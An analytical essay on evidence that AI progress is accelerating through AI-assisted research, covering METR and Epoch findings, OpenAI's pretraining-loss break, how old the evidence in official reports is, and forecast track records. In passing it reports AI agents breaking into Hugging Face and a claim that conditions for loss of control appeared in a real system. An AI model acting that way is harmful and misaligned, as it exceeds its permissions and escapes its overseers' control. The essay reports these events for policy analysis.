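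Epoch AI found a pattern that fits this account. On three of its four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with a steeper line for reasoning models than for other models. METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI assistance influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it differs about what keeps the pace high now, and its reasons are redacted. Scores over the next year should help to settle this. If Anthropic made a one-off change in how it trains models, its scores should keep rising along the new, steeper line, but if AI's help is compounding, the line should bend upwards.

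The shape of the acceleration is also uncertain. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

Industry-wide figures can also mislead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose. If one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and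 6.4-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays constant.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second METR analysis, from 24 November, uses a different measure, pretraining loss, from a different company, OpenAI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it is trained to reason and follow instructions. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

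This does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. Broader capability indices also show no comparable break this year. In a research note of 5 December, METR suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output, for instance when they reason at length, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

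OpenAI may also have been catching up after a delay. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once, in a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. At the old rate, two years of progress would lower loss by only 0.044, well under half of the fall since February. But the old rate is low if OpenAI was stuck for much of that period, so the accumulated improvements could have been larger. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from catching up and how much from AI's help.

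The companies' chief scientists have begun to treat these figures as a matter of public safety. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI accepts that publishing them would give competitors a clearer picture, but thinks shared safety measures are more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He proposes that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve in reply on 4 December. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but warns that a limit based on loss alone would have drawbacks, including giving companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

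Tests of public models are also becoming less useful. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A government that relies on public tests could therefore see less of the change as it grows.

### How old is the evidence in official reports?

The gap between a report's newest evidence and its publication matters more when AI improves faster. If task lengths double every *d* months, then over a gap of *g* months they grow by a factor of

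2^(g/d).

For a nine-month gap, the factor is 2^(9/7) ≈ 2.4 with a doubling time of seven months, 2^(9/4) ≈ 4.8 with four months, and 8 with the three months that fits more recent software results. The table applies the formula to several official documents, counting in calendar months.

| Document | Newest evidence | Published | Gap | Growth, 7-month doubling | Growth, 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
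| GO-Science scenarios of 2023 | Autumn 2023 | April 2025 | About 17 months | 5.4× | 19× |
| OECD capability ratings | November 2024 | June 2025 | 7 months | 2.0× | 3.4× |
| AISI Trends Report | October 2025 | December 2025 | 2 months | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| OECD scenarios | October 2025 | February 2026 | 4 months | 1.5× | 2.0× |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | November 2025 | February 2026 | 3 months | 1.3× | 1.7× |
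| US threat assessment | 14 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | 4 days | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| GO-Science scenarios of 2026 | February 2026 (time horizons) | June 2026 | 4 months | 1.5× | 2.0× |

The median gap is four months, which is short for a document that many people have to review. The American threat assessment is the most up to date but contains the least about how fast AI is improving, so a short gap doesn't guarantee useful content. By contrast, the OECD's ratings are detailed but were 15 months old when its February 2026 scenario paper used them as a starting point.

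Most of the delay comes after publication. A civil servant who used GO-Science's 2026 scenarios in November was relying on a time horizon from February, nine months earlier. The newest evidence in the International AI Safety Report was a year old by then. In a year, task lengths grow 3.3-fold if they double every seven months, 8-fold if they double every four months and 16-fold if they double every three. Annual publication makes the delay hard to avoid, although short updates between editions help.

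Besides task length, the gap can be measured by the share of Anthropic's research that AI leads. That share was 1% in March 2026, so by this measure a report whose evidence ended then missed very little, but it would have been badly out of date by August. Some of what looks like official slowness in early 2026 was therefore accurate, because AI was leading very little research then.

### Which dated expectations held up?

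Few official documents make predictions with a date, so there are not many to check.

| Source | Expectation | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Blumenthal, July 2023 | Superhuman AI perhaps a couple of years away | It had not arrived by July 2025 | Too fast |
| Earliest expert estimate in the UK annex, October 2023 | AGI in 2025 | It had not arrived by the end of that year | Too fast |
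| UK assessment of generative AI, October 2023 | Full automation of hacking unlikely by 2025 | AISI still found models struggling with realistic multi-step attacks that December | About right |
| UN expert survey, May 2024 | 74% expected technical change to speed up within 18 months | Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast | Right |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated advanced cyberattacks unlikely before 2027 | Models completed simulated attacks by May 2026, and AI agents broke into Hugging Face that summer | Probably too slow |
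| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | No immediate risk of loss of control from current systems | By September its chair saw all three conditions for it in a real system | Out of date within eight months |

The expectations that proved too fast date from 2023, and those that proved too slow date from 2025 and 2026. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they are not equally official. Blumenthal was paraphrasing witnesses who had not quite said what he attributed to them, and the estimate of 2025 was the earliest date in a range that ran to 2070. Still, these cases offer little evidence that governments have consistently exaggerated how fast AI is improving.

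Insiders' forecasts have also missed in both directions. Jack Clark expected truly transformative AI around the end of 2026, and whether it has arrived is debatable at best. Anthropic predicted in 2023 that nobody would catch the leaders of 2025 and 2026, which also looks doubtful so far. According to nostalgebraist, the lead has since passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, and AISI found that recent open-weight models trailed closed ones on cyber tasks by only four to seven months.

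### Why official reports and insiders differ

Review usually takes a few months, so it explains only a small part of the difference. The need for consensus matters mainly in summit declarations. The International AI Safety Report did not need any government's approval, but it also found little evidence on automated research.

Secrecy is a better explanation. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer when the data include unreleased models. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier company document, to about 1.9. Outside specialists who didn't need a committee's approval also missed the acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. If well-informed people who could publish whenever they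 liked were this far off, the UN and the OECD would have missed it even with a faster review process.

Insiders also have a commercial interest in what people believe. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR's findings appeared shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, which sought a $1.4 trillion valuation. Investors might pay more for a company whose product is about to improve itself. But insiders can also have a reason to understate progress, since crossing its own threshold would presumably bring Anthropic extra duties and attention from regulators. In August, the company's public statement was more modest than its private one.

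Salvaggio describes METR's investigation as commissioned by Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Anthropic's control over what METR could see and publish limits METR's independence more seriously than money does. A legislature with the power to demand records could get around this control, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress use that power.

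People who expect AI to advance quickly may be more likely to join AI companies. The company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were more confident about automating research than the academics were. The company researchers could be right because they see better models, or they could have held these views before they were hired. Interviewing people only once can't show which explanation is correct. Asking new employees for forecasts in their first week and again a year later would be more informative. Not everyone working on automation expects a fast takeoff, either. Ege Erdil, whose company aims to automate all work, doubts that a rapid intelligence explosion is likely.

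Commercial interest and selection are better reasons to discount insiders' forecasts than to discount their measurements. An outsider with access can check a measurement, such as whether AI completed a task, but no one can yet check a forecast of what will happen when AI does all tasks.

### The disagreement that better data would not remove

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asked its panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, assuming this happens by 2100, the median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert said 2050. Many insiders expect AI research to be automated decades before those dates.

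Part of the difference comes from the question, since a single occupation that AI is slow to master can delay the date for "every occupation". If there were 100 such occupations and AI had an independent 95% chance of mastering each by 2035, it would have less than a 1% chance of mastering them all. The effect would be weaker in practice because success in one field makes success in others more likely. But someone could, without contradiction, expect AI to automate AI research in 2028 and to beat the best lawyers, teachers and managers only much later. The panel also answered months before METR's findings came out, so its members may have changed their minds since.

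The panel's dates are not estimates of takeoff speed either. Someone who says 2047 could expect slow progress throughout, or decades of obstacles followed by a very fast takeoff. In an earlier round of the survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute tried to examine a possible cause of a fast takeoff. It asked about AI R&D specifically because some experts believe that AI's help in building AI will lead to an explosion of capabilities.

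Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects progress to be extremely rapid by the standards of other technologies. But he argues that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. For example, if every gain in AI brings a further gain a fifth as large, an initial improvement of 100 leads to another 20, then 4, and so on, and the total never exceeds 125.

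Naam wrote this in September 2026 and argued that there were then no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's November findings weaken that claim but don't refute the rest of his case, because a company can double its pace once with better tools and still face diminishing returns afterwards. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the question needs better data.

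Salvaggio doubts that the gains METR measured are of the right kind. Benchmarks favour tasks whose answers a computer can check, and developers now train models on such tasks. He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers and had to design and run their own studies. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment but could not do the rest. They made poor use of feedback and persisted with approaches that had plainly failed.

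METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, so the two findings can both be true. If humans still have to choose hypotheses and abandon bad ones, those steps will limit the overall speed-up, as Amdahl's law predicts. If agents learn these skills next, their failure reflects only the limits of that summer's models. A forecast of AI's future in engineering based on the agents of 2023 would have been badly wrong by 2026.

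Cotra draws the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. A naive extrapolation, in which each acceleration helps cause the next, implies superintelligence within a year of the METR report. No official assessment since 2023 has made a claim as strong or as easy to test. If accelerations do compound in this way, the result should be visible by November 2027, six months after the UN panel's next annual report is due.
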